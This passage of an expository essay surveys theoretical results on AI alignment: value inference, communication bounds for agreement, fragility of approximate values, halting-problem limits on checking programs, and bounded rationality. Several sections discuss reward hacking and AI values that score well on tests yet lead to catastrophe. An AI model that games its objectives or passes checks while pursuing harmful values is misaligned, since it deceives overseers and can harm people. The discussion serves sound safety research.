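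Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the true explanation is probably longer than the simplest one that fits the same behaviour, because it separates what people want from the mistakes they make, and the behaviour alone doesn't contain that information. If it is 50 bits longer, Solomonoff's prior gives it about 10^15 times less weight. Reversing both the values and the way of choosing in the true explanation also produces another that fits the behaviour equally well and is only a few bits longer. They conclude that an agent needs assumptions about people that it can't get from observation, such as that someone who regrets a choice has probably made a mistake.

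Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the same reasoning would apply to physics. We can split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in many ways, some of them absurd, yet physicists seem to manage with a preference for simplicity. This gives us good reason to doubt that the true explanation of a person must be much longer than the absurd ones. But the split matters more for values. A physicist who only wants to make predictions could use any split that fits, while a helper who has to bring either cake or salad needs to know which part of the explanation is the values.

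Rohin Shah and colleagues tested in 2019 whether a program could learn how simulated agents make mistakes. They gave it either tasks for which it already knew the agents' goals or the assumption that the agents were close to optimal. Learning the mistakes could work better than assuming the wrong kind of mistake, but it required an approximate planning method that lost more accuracy than the learning gained. So the theorem doesn't rule out learning values with an extra assumption, though a sound assumption may still be hard to use.

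### Agreeing about many objectives

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much people and AI systems have to communicate before they agree. Its model has N agents and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different priors over the states and different private information. They agree if, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

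Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, any method of reaching agreement has to exchange a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to:

M × N² × log(1/ε).

This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. If we ignore the constant factor, 10 agents with 5 objectives and an ε of 0.001 need about 5,000 bits, and 100 agents with 50 objectives need about 5 million.

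Nayebi describes this as showing that encoding all human values is intractable. But 5 million bits is about 625 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs, and the formula is a polynomial. The number of bits grows exponentially only if the number of objectives or agents does, as when there is a separate objective for every possible state of the world. If people's many values follow from a few shared concerns, the agents may need to discuss only those.

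A stronger bound applies when the agents first work out a shared prior in a particular way and each bit changes their beliefs only gradually. The cost then also grows with the number of states, D, and with the distance between the agents' priors, ν:

M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)).

With 10 agents, 5 objectives and a distance of 0.5, a world described by 20 yes-or-no facts requires about 33 megabytes, and one described by 40 requires about 34 terabytes. The increase comes from treating every combination of facts as a separate state with nothing in common with the others. Arbitrary values caused a similar increase for the relief team.

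Nayebi gives a method that always achieves agreement in this model. When the agents have limited computing power, the upper bound on the steps one such method needs can exceed the number of atoms in the universe, even for two agents with a single objective and very loose standards. A better method might be much faster.

A separate lower bound covers methods in which agents learn about each other by drawing random samples. If two priors differ only in a very rare state, the agents need a huge number of samples to notice. For example, 100,000 samples would miss a one-in-a-million state about 90% of the time. Nayebi infers that *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well without doing what people wanted, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough world, and suggests concentrating testing on the states where mistakes would be most dangerous. Agreement also becomes easier if the agents settle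 on a short list of objectives, start with similar priors, or use known structure to reduce the number of states.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues argue in *Position* that no system that learns from people's ratings can at once represent diverse values accurately, run in polynomial time, and withstand both manipulation and changed conditions.

In Nayebi's model, all the agents use the same scoring function for each objective and disagree only because they have different beliefs about the world. Two people who know all the same facts but disagree about how much privacy matters don't fit this model unless the importance of privacy counts as another unknown fact. The bounds therefore describe how hard it is to share information, and they don't show how to settle a disagreement about values. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the agents are right.

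### When an approximate encoding is enough

If people can't specify their values exactly, an agent must work with an approximation. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask when this can end in catastrophe in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, developers check that an agent's values are close to human values and then let it optimise the world without limit. They call the agent's values *catastrophic* if optimising them inevitably pushes human value to its lowest possible level.

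In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. People give the four possible settings scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent's scores are the same except that it gives the crash a score of 1, so it causes the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people don't consider any state perfect, a single wrong score can cause a catastrophe, however many states there are. With 20 switches, the agent could be right about all but one of the 1,048,576 settings and still cause a catastrophe.

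If people consider many states perfect, an agent's values can contain more errors without guaranteeing the worst outcome, because a wrong score can then only tie with the right ones. If 300 of 1,000 states are perfect and people's scores take at least three different values, values that guarantee the worst outcome must contain at least 301 errors. An agent with one wrong score might still break the tie in favour of the bad state. If it chose at random among the 301 states it considered perfect, the chance of this would be about 0.3%. Cross and colleagues show that when the states form a continuum and value changes smoothly, catastrophic values can pass any test that limits only how often large errors occur, because the agent's values can match people's almost everywhere and have a narrow spike at the worst point.

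These tests limit how common errors are, but not how large they can be. An approximate encoding is good enough if its largest error is small. If the agent's score for every state is within 0.05 of the correct one, the state it scores highest is at most 0.1 worse than the true best, because the first score can be at most 0.05 too high and the second at most 0.05 too low. Being right nearly all the time is a much weaker condition, and it may not be enough, because an agent that searches for the highest score is likely to find the states whose scores are too high.

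Cross and colleagues also consider an agent that cares about all the same things as people but weighs them differently. A restaurant's owner might care about the number of meals served and how satisfied the customers are. An agent that wants more of both will always choose an efficient combination, meaning one where it can't increase either without reducing the other. But it might serve as many meals as possible and leave every customer unhappy. If the possible combinations are limited, the agent's choice of weights can leave the owner with as little as the worst efficient combination in the long run, but no less. If that combination is worth 0.6 to the owner, then 0.6 is the least the owner can get.

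The theorems show that catastrophic values can pass certain tests, but they don't show that training is likely to produce such values. Cross and colleagues say that the values in their continuous example are not particularly natural, and that estimating the danger would require a prior over the values that training might produce. A prior that favors simple values wouldn't settle the question because, like Solomonoff's prior, it would depend on the choice of programming language.

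They suggest limiting how hard an agent optimises, for example with *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from a top share of its options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. With 20 switches and a single wrong score, an agent that picks from the top 1% would cause the crash about once in 10,000 choices, while one that always maximises would cause it every time. If 0.1% of the scores were wrong, the risk could be as high as 10%, because all the errors might be in the top 1%. Choosing from a larger share would reduce the risk, but the agent would choose worse settings on average when its scores were right.

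## Whether the halting problem puts moral judgement beyond machines

Most of the moral problems that Stenseke analyses would take too long to solve in the worst case, but a program with unlimited time could solve them. No program can solve the halting problem, however long it runs. Two arguments that moral judgement is beyond machines rely on this fact. One is that acting rightly can depend on knowing what a program will do, and the other is that a machine's own moral reasoning might never end. The halting theorem rules out a general method for checking the behaviour of every possible program, but not a particular machine that always reaches a decision. It also gives no reason to think that people do better.

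### Why no program can predict every program

Suppose a program H takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always answers correctly whether that program would eventually stop on that input. We could then write a program C that takes a program's text and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H's answer is yes, C loops forever, and if it is no, C stops. If C stops when given its own text, H's correct answer is yes, which makes C loop forever. If C never stops, H's correct answer is no, which makes C stop. Both cases are contradictory, so H can't exist.

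Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) point out in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* that anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. The hard part is establishing that a program will never stop, because one that is still running after a year might stop tomorrow.

*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends the result to the input-output behaviour of programs. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether this behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it would order a missile strike on at least one input. For any program B and input y, we can write a new program that runs B on y and then orders a strike. The new program orders the strike if and only if B stops on y, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a program would order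 a strike would solve the halting problem. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar construction to show that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it would harm people.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 1,000 lines. It also doesn't cover whether a program stops on a given input within a million steps, which anyone can check by running it for that long.

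### The saboteur's railway switch

Englert and colleagues construct a series of dilemmas about a runaway trolley. In the early ones, the agent fails for ordinary reasons. For example, it shoots a saboteur to stop her from throwing a switch, not knowing that the switch has rusted in place. In the last dilemma, however, one choice is clearly right, the agent has all the relevant information, and nothing happens by chance.

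The saboteur, who claims to have reformed, has designed an automatic control for the switch and hands over its complete code. A robot guard must release her if the software will never send a train onto a track where people are working, and otherwise keep her in custody. In one version, she also promises that the software takes at most c × n + c steps to process n signals, for some fixed number c. This promise rules out endless loops, which seems to make the guard's task easier.

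The task is still undecidable. For any program B and input y, we can write switch software that counts the signals it has received and runs B on y for that number of steps. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the train towards the workers; otherwise, it keeps them safe. The software always finishes quickly, but some sequence of signals causes a crash if and only if B eventually stops. A guard that was always right about such software could therefore solve the halting problem. Any guard that follows an algorithm must, in at least one case, release a saboteur, hold an innocent engineer or fail to reach a decision.

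B could be a search for a fourth power that is the sum of three other fourth powers. The mathematician Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that there are none, and nobody knew he was wrong until the 1980s. A guard in 1970 would have had the full code and still not known whether any sequence of signals could cause a crash. The smallest example is:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

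If B tests sets of three numbers one at a time, in order of the largest, it needs more than 10^16 steps to reach the crash. A switch that receives one signal per second for 50 years gets only about 1.6 billion signals, so this crash would never happen on a real railway. The software still counts as malicious in the dilemma because the guard has to consider inputs of every length. If the number of signals is limited, whether software is malicious becomes decidable. A single run on the longest input would be enough to decide this for B, though other software might require checking every possible sequence of signals.

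The theorem is also about a guard that must judge every possible program. For any one program, either "always release" or "always detain" gives the right answer, just as one of three one-line programs gives the correct result of chess under perfect play. Englert and colleagues accept that the cases on which a guard fails may be rare and contrived. They add that it is hard to define what share of programs is difficult, because that share depends on how programs are written down.

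They also worry that a government might excuse a war crime by an autonomous weapon as a provably unavoidable exception. The theorem wouldn't support that excuse, because although it shows that every weapon's program fails on some case, a different program could have handled that case correctly.

Much of the dilemma's force comes from allowing only two choices. In practice, the guard could release the engineer without installing her software. That might be the right choice given the evidence, even if the software later turned out to be safe.

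### A drone that might never finish deliberating

The argument about a machine's own reasoning starts with a machine that learns moral principles from examples. It judges each new act by checking it against its existing commitments, and each check can raise further questions. Since no general method can determine whether such a process will end, the argument goes, the machine can't be guaranteed to reach a decision. A moral agent must be able to decide, so the machine isn't one. For example, a military drone might be considering a strike on a building where civilians may be sheltering. If its reasoning never ends, it neither fires nor calls off the strike, while a human pilot could fall back on a quick intuitive judgement.

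The theorem shows that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Many particular programs provably stop, so it is a mistake to infer that a particular machine can't be guaranteed to finish. If the drone has 200 commitments and checks the act against each of them once, it finishes after 200 checks. Comparing every pair of commitments for conflicts adds 19,900 more.

Even when questions raise further questions, a designer can prove that the process ends if the new questions are always simpler. Suppose a question of level k raises at most two questions of level k − 1, and a question of level 0 raises none. A question of level 3 then leads to at most 15 questions, including itself. In 1949 Turing described a general way to prove that a process ends, which is to find a whole number that gets smaller at every step but can't fall below zero. Here that number can be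 the total weight of the open questions, where a question of level k has weight 3^k. Replacing a question with two from the level below cuts its weight by a third, so the total always falls.

The argument is stronger if the machine's principles can express very complicated conditions. Church and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every statement and set of premises in *first-order logic* (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether the statement follows from the premises. A drone that had to prove an act consistent with such premises might search forever. If its principles are conditions on a fixed number of yes-or-no facts, the check always ends, although it may take exponentially long. Designers may therefore have to choose between more expressive principles and reasoning that is sure to finish.

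A time limit guarantees that even reasoning in first-order logic will end. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intends. A weapon that can't do so must break off the attack or get further input from an operator, so a drone still computing at the deadline would not carry on. Breaking off might be the wrong choice, for example if the drone was defending a hospital from a missile, but it is still a decision. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the 2023 policy within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

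The claim that a moral agent must always be able to decide is also doubtful. A person who agonises over a choice until it is too late is still a moral agent, and we may blame them for the delay.

### What it costs to guarantee that a machine stops

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that nobody can check every possible AI system. It proposes building systems from components that provably have a desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it, which gives infinitely many systems with that property. For example, a standard neural network with a fixed number of layers always stops, because each layer performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations.

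A system that always stops can still produce bad outputs. Melo and colleagues assume that there is a *judge function*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If inputs have L bits, a tester can check all 2^L of them. That takes about a million checks for 20 bits, but about 10^236 for a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels.

It takes much less work to run the judge function on each output as the system produces it, and to replace any unacceptable output with a default that the function accepts. The combined system then satisfies the judge function on every input, as long as both programs always stop. However, it is slower, and it is less useful whenever it falls back on the default. If the default is "don't fire", a drone that never fires could pass every test. The guarantee is also only as good as the judge function, and Melo and colleagues say that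 defining this function is the main practical difficulty.

Many AI agents run a model over and over in a loop, so the agent may never stop even though each run of the model does. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a utility function that subtracts a growing cost from the reward R(s) for reaching state s at time t:

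U(t, s) = R(s) − α × e^(βt).

If no reward exceeds 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1 per minute, the penalty exceeds any possible reward after about 46 minutes. The counter seems more reliable, because it works whatever the agent is trying to do. The penalty works only if the agent maximises this function and can avoid further penalties by stopping. Both methods may leave long tasks unfinished.

Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteeing that a system stops makes its other properties decidable. The railway switch is a counterexample, because its software stops on every input but the risk of a crash is still undecidable. The claim does hold if a fixed counter limits the system's whole lifetime, because the system can then read only a limited amount of input. That leaves finitely many cases to check, though there may still be far too many. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 as an example of a tractable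 limit, but checking that many cases would take a million computers 38 years at a billion cases per second each.

### Whether people escape the limit

Englert and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether a human guard could always judge the switch software correctly. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a computer with unlimited memory can carry out any step-by-step method that a person can. If a computer could also simulate everything in the brain that contributes to judgement, the halting theorem would apply to people too.

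People could escape the limit only if human judgement involved something that no computer can simulate. Even that might not be enough. Truly random coin tosses don't follow an algorithm, but a guard who decided by tossing coins would often be wrong. Human judgement would also have to be reliable for programs of any length, including ones too long to read in a lifetime.

No track record could prove that someone can tell whether any given program will halt. A person can judge only finitely many programs, and for any finite list there is a computer program that stores the right answers. But there is plenty of evidence of people failing. For about two centuries, mathematicians couldn't tell whether a search for a counterexample to Euler's conjecture would ever stop.

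The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people surpass machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. Gödel had shown that if a set of formal rules is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and can be applied by a computer, then some true statement can't be proved from it. Lucas claimed that a person can see that this statement is true, so no such set of rules can capture the human mind. The usual reply is that the person can see only that the statement is true *if* the rules are consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To know that the statement is true, the person would have to know that the rules are consistent. It seems unlikely that anyone could know this about rules complicated enough to describe a human mind.

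Quick intuition doesn't exempt humans from the halting problem either. A pilot who acts on instinct decides by cutting deliberation short, as does a drone with a time limit. The pilot's instinct may well be better than the drone's default, but that depends on what each has learned, not on the halting theorem.

### Checking programs from strangers

The limit on checking other programs remains. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly capable AI systems while never being wrong, always giving an answer and finishing in a reasonable time.

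One objection is that real computers have finite memory. A computer with m bits of memory and no further input has only 2^m possible states, so within 2^m steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and loop forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for any one real computer, though this method is far too slow to be practical even for a megabit of memory. Gumbau Mezquita's result also covers the class of all finite hardware. It uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is true in some finite structure. Checking larger and larger structures will eventually find an example if one exists, but can never show that none does.

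A checker can be very useful without meeting all three requirements. Programmers have tools that try to prove that software stops and return "unknown" when they can't settle the question. These tools have succeeded on moderately large industrial programs, including Windows device drivers. A tool that always returned "unknown" would never be wrong, so a tool's value depends on how often it gives a definite answer about software that people actually write.

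Saboteurs can write software whose safety a tool can't determine. Englert and colleagues therefore recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a formal specification of what their software should do, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. Finding the proof may be very hard, but checking it only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. A guard who installs nothing without a valid proof will never accept software that violates its specification, but will turn away some honest engineers whose software is safe.

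## What can be guaranteed to agents with limited time and information

Agents with limited time and information can get guarantees if the standard is attainable, rather than the best possible action, just as software checkers can if they are allowed to return "unknown". The standard might be a preset level of quality, the best program the agent's machine can run, or the most successful adviser on a list. Someone still has to choose the level, find the program or draw up the list, which can be as hard as the original problem.

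### Stopping at good enough

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people with limited time *satisfice*, meaning they take the first option that reaches a preset aspiration level. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. The second gamble's payoffs all lie between $5.50 and $9.75, so this person can take it without looking at the other five.

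The rule doesn't specify the level, but sometimes we can calculate the best one. Suppose a tenant views flats one at a time. Each flat's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each viewing costs 0.02 on the same scale. If the best flat so far has quality a, one more viewing improves on it by (1 − a)²/2 on average. This equals the cost of a viewing when a is 0.8, so the tenant should take the first flat above 0.8. That takes five viewings on average and gives an average quality of 0.9, or 0.8 after costs. Viewing 50 flats before choosing would give an average quality of 0.98, but the viewings would cost 1.

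Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 proof by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adjustable level is the best strategy for certain problems where information is costly. But the tenant's calculation requires knowing how quality varies among flats, which a newcomer to the city may not know. *Embodied Heuristics* (2021) objects that Simon wanted to study how people decide under that kind of uncertainty, and that economists later reinterpreted his idea as optimisation with extra costs.

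### The best program for a given machine

Satisficing adjusts one number in a fixed design. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, consider every design the agent's hardware could run. They reject the usual ideal of an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, because working out that action takes time and the world changes meanwhile. A chess program that always finds the best move is no use if it takes 10^50 times too long. They call an agent *bounded-optimal* if it runs the program l that maximises:

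V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run.

V is the expected value of running a program in a class of environments E with known probabilities, including any losses from being slow. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs (the number has about 20 million digits), so at least one of them must be the best at tournament chess. The standard of running the best program the machine can hold is therefore always attainable, although nobody may know which program that is.

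In one example, an agent has three decision rules. The quick rule gives an answer worth 0.2 in 2 seconds, the medium rule gives one worth 0.5 in 5 seconds, and the slow rule gives one worth 0.7 in 7 seconds. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds. At the deadline, the agent uses its best finished answer, or gets nothing if it has none.

| Program | Calculation | Expected value |
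|---|---|---|
| Quick rule only | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium rule only | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow rule only | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |

No other sequence does better, so the highest value available is 0.25. An agent that got the slow rule's answer instantly would earn 0.7, but no program on this machine can do that. If the quick rule took only 1 second, running it before the medium rule would be worth 0.30, which beats the medium rule alone, but running it afterwards would not. If the agent knew the deadline in advance, it should run the best rule that finishes in time.

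Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail-sorting machine that has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives. The machine could choose from 40 neural networks, of which the slower ones were more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. Suppose the agent has to learn its rules from experience. If each learned rule is within 0.01 of the best of its kind and each estimate of a rule's quality is within 0.005 of the truth, the resulting program is at most 0.02 worse than the bounded-optimal one. This result requires a stream of separate decisions from an unchanging distribution.

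Under strict bounded optimality, a slightly faster processor can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser version modelled on complexity theory. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if speeding up its machine by some fixed factor k makes its worst case, in all sufficiently complex environments, at least as good as that of any other program on the original machine.

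In this version, a single universal program can handle any deadline by running the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, one after another. With the original three rules, it does nothing for the first deadline, runs the quick rule for each of the next two, and then runs the slow rule. On a machine four times faster, it has the quick rule's answer after 0.5 seconds and the slow rule's after 2.75. The "quick, then medium" program on the original machine has its two answers after 2 and 7 seconds, so the universal program is never behind.

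Running four times as fast is always enough for the universal program to match any other program, if each of its components is the best for its deadline. To match what another program could finish in t seconds, it needs to finish the component for the next deadline on its list. That component is allowed less than 2t seconds, and all the earlier components together take less time than it is allowed, so the total is less than 4t. The program still needs either a signal that the deadline has arrived or an aspiration level at which to stop.

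The factor k can be much larger than 4 when the components are only asymptotically optimal. Even a program that needs a machine a billion times faster meets the definition. Russell and Subramanian also expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve once the designer has many kinds of program to consider.

### Keeping up with the best adviser

A bounded-optimal program is best for a known distribution of environments. Regret guarantees don't need a distribution. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, describes an agent with N advisers, who could be people, forecasting programs or fixed rules such as "always take the bridge". The agent follows one adviser in each of T rounds, using an algorithm called *Hedge*, which belongs to a family known as multiplicative weights:

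1. Give every adviser a weight of 1.
2. Pick an adviser at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follow that adviser's recommendation.
3. See how much each adviser's recommendation lost or would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), then return to step 2.

The number η controls how quickly the agent loses trust in an adviser. If η is ln 2, a loss of 1 halves the weight. Here are three rounds with that setting:

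| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Losses of A, B, C | Agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.20 |

The agent's expected total loss is about 1.62. The best advisers, A and B, each lose 1, so the agent's regret is 0.62.

To see why the regret stays small, consider the sum of all the weights, which starts at N. If the agent's expected loss in a round is x, the update multiplies this sum by at most e^(−ηx + η²/8), by a standard inequality for losses between 0 and 1. After T rounds, the sum is at most N × e^(−ηA + Tη²/8), where A is the agent's expected total loss. The best adviser's weight is e^(−ηB), where B is that adviser's total loss, and one weight can't exceed the sum of all of them. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

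A − B ≤ ln N/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large because the agent is slow to abandon bad advisers. A large η makes the second term large because the agent overreacts to single rounds. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N/T), which gives a bound that *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) quotes from a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi:

regret ≤ √(T ln N/2).

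With 100 advisers and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.06, and the agent's expected loss exceeds the best adviser's by at most about 152, or 0.015 per round. A million advisers would raise this bound only to about 263. An agent that doesn't know the number of rounds in advance can restart the algorithm each time the number of rounds played doubles, which increases the bound by a constant factor.

The guarantee holds for every sequence of losses, even one that an opponent chooses after watching the agent's earlier moves, but the agent must choose its actions randomly. Hazan describes one adviser who always recommends A and another who always recommends B. If the agent's choice is predictable, an opponent can make it wrong in every round, while one of the advisers must be right at least half the time. An opponent who must set the losses before the agent's random pick can't do this.

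Hedge has to update every weight, so it is impractical when each of the exponentially many routes through a city counts as an adviser. Hazan avoids this by keeping probabilities for individual roads instead of whole routes. Hedge also requires the loss of every adviser in each round, but a driver usually learns only the travel time of the route taken. Other algorithms work with only that information, but their regret bound grows like √(TN ln N), which is roughly ten times Hedge's when there are 100 advisers. Regret also takes each round's losses as given, even if the agent's earlier actions caused them, so an agent whose first move leads into a trap can still have small regret.

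### Why this isn't a free lunch in Wolpert's sense

Suppose a fair coin decides the right answer in each of 10,000 rounds, and 100 advisers guess at random. All sequences of answers are then equally likely, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, so every method, including Hedge, is wrong 5,000 times on average. The luckiest adviser is wrong only about 4,875 times on average, so the agent's average regret is about 125. This is within the limit of 152, even though there was nothing to learn. It follows that no algorithm can guarantee a regret much below 125, so Hedge is close to the best possible.

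The guarantee is relative to the best adviser, and even that one may be bad. If the best adviser is wrong 9,000 times, the bound allows the agent to be wrong 9,152 times. For yes-or-no questions, the agent can prevent this by adding one adviser who always answers yes and another who always answers no. One of the two is wrong at most half the time, so the agent's expected number of errors can't exceed about 5,152. Doing much better requires an adviser who knows something about the environment.

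Hedge never trails any adviser by more than 152 in expectation, but it can beat a bad adviser by nearly 10,000. Hedge and that adviser still tie on average over all sequences, because Hedge wins by a large margin on extremely few of them. Empirical risk minimisation likewise ties on average with its opposite.

### Schurz's answer to Hume

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses these results to argue that induction can be justified, most fully in his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*. He treats every available prediction method as an adviser, whether science, a crystal ball or the rule "expect a change". *Meta-induction* is the strategy of weighting these methods by their past success. The regret theorem shows that, in the long run, meta-induction does at least as well as the best method in every possible world, and the proof doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past. Ordinary induction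 has so far predicted better than its rivals, so following meta-induction now means using ordinary induction.

This seems to avoid Hume's circle, because a mathematical theorem, rather than another induction, justifies trusting a good track record. But Schurz claims only that meta-induction is optimal among the available methods, not that it will succeed. If the world became patternless tomorrow, it would fail along with every other method.

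The theorem also guarantees little in the short run, and almost nothing about a single prediction, such as one about tomorrow's oatmeal. With 100 methods and ten predictions, the bound on the regret is 4.8, almost half the number of predictions.

In 2010 the philosopher Eckhart Arnold pointed out that the optimality result fails for infinitely many competing methods. Starting with unequal weights is one way to handle an infinite list, and *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) includes this option in its definition of Hedge. The ln N in the bound then becomes ln(1/σ), where σ is the best method's initial share of the weight. The initial shares work like a prior, which again raises the question of how to justify one.

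Tom Sterkenburg concluded in 2020 that Schurz's argument comes remarkably close to justifying induction, but that it supports only sticking with induction for now. If another method overtook induction, meta-induction would recommend switching to it. Sterkenburg's conclusion seems right. This justification is weaker than most people want from a solution to Hume's problem, but it may be enough for someone who has to act today.

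In a 2023 reply to Schurz, Wolpert accepted that meta-induction has a real advantage in how its errors relate to those of its advisers, which the no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out. His main objection was to a prior that Schurz favours, which makes every frequency equally likely instead of every sequence. Over three mornings, this prior gives zero, one, two and three tasty bowls of oatmeal a probability of 1/4 each. After two tasty bowls, the chance of a third is then 3/4, compared with 1/2 if all eight sequences are equally likely. Wolpert argued that a great deal of evidence from statistical physics contradicts this prior. The regret theorem doesn't use any prior, so this objection doesn't affect the central part of Schurz's argument.

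### Deciding how long to think

An agent that considers whether thinking is worth the time must spend time on that decision too. Suppose comparing two routes takes a driver one minute and saves three minutes of driving on average. The comparison is worth making, but if the driver spends two minutes working that out, the gain disappears. Deciding whether to work it out would take more time, and so on without end. In his review of the economic case for limited rationality, *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), John Conlisk treated this regress as a serious obstacle to models in which people optimise their own deliberation.

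Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, replies that a single model can contain the regress. The agent's options include acting now, thinking first, thinking about whether to think, and so on beyond all finite levels. The agent takes the option it perceives as best, so economists can consistently describe limited agents as optimisers. This defends a way of modelling people, but it doesn't give the driver a method for choosing when to stop, and the option that seems best may be a poor one. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) points out that people do stop at some finite level in daily life, and asks what makes it rational to do so.

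Russell and Subramanian propose optimising the program in advance. A designer can spend months on a mail sorter that will make millions of decisions, and the sorter never has to calculate whether further computation is worthwhile. This moves the work to before the agent runs, when more time is available, but the designer's time is limited too.

Small problems of this kind have exact solutions. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) treats thinking as a Markov decision process in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations. Suppose an agent has 20 options, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and a safe option worth 0.5. Each check of an option subtracts 0.1 from the agent's payoff. If only one option is left to check, checking it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.65, more than the safe option's 0.5. Working backwards from there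 shows that the best strategy is to satisfice, checking options until one turns out to be worth 1, which yields almost 0.8 on average.

Each of the 20 options can be good, bad or unchecked, so there are 3^20 possible states of belief, or about 3.5 billion. The calculation is easy only because the options are all alike. Russell and Subramanian warn that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original decision.

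### Can anyone find the best shortcut?

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people. According to their *resource-rational analysis*, the best heuristic (a simple rule for making decisions) is the one that maximises:

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort.

Lieder and Griffiths argue that resource rationality explains many apparent biases, such as considering only a few possible outcomes, as sensible uses of a limited brain. But in experiments on judging which way dots are moving, people gather more evidence before deciding than would earn them the most reward per second. Lieder and Griffiths present the theory mainly as a way of generating models to test, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

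Critics object that accounting for the time and effort of thinking makes the optimisation problem harder. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve this problem, because evolution, learning and childhood development have already supplied good heuristics for most decisions, and people may use further heuristics to choose among them.

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this only moves the difficulty to evolution. They model evolution as a search problem. The input is a set of situations, a set of possible actions and a score between 0 and 1 for how well each action suits each situation. A solution is a mind whose actions reach a required average score and whose resource use stays below a limit. They prove that this search is NP-hard for resource-rational minds, even if the required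 score is far below the maximum.

The proof translates a known NP-hard problem into the search for such a mind. For example, 30 guests may be willing to sit only in certain groups of three, and the problem is to decide whether ten of those groups can seat everyone exactly once. A fast method for finding good minds would also solve every seating problem of this kind quickly. A mind that always maximises utility is easy to find, because a short program that checks every option will do, but it would be much too slow to use.

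Rich and colleagues add that random mutation doesn't exempt evolution from this limit, since they assume, as most computer scientists do, that randomised search is no more powerful than other efficient computation. But their theorem covers all possible sets of situations and scores, while evolution has faced only the ones that occurred on Earth. They suspect that the world is "friendly", meaning that its problems tend to be ones that minds and evolution can solve, and say this still needs explaining. Their result therefore refutes the idea that evolution could find good heuristics in every environment, but leaves open whether it found them in ours.

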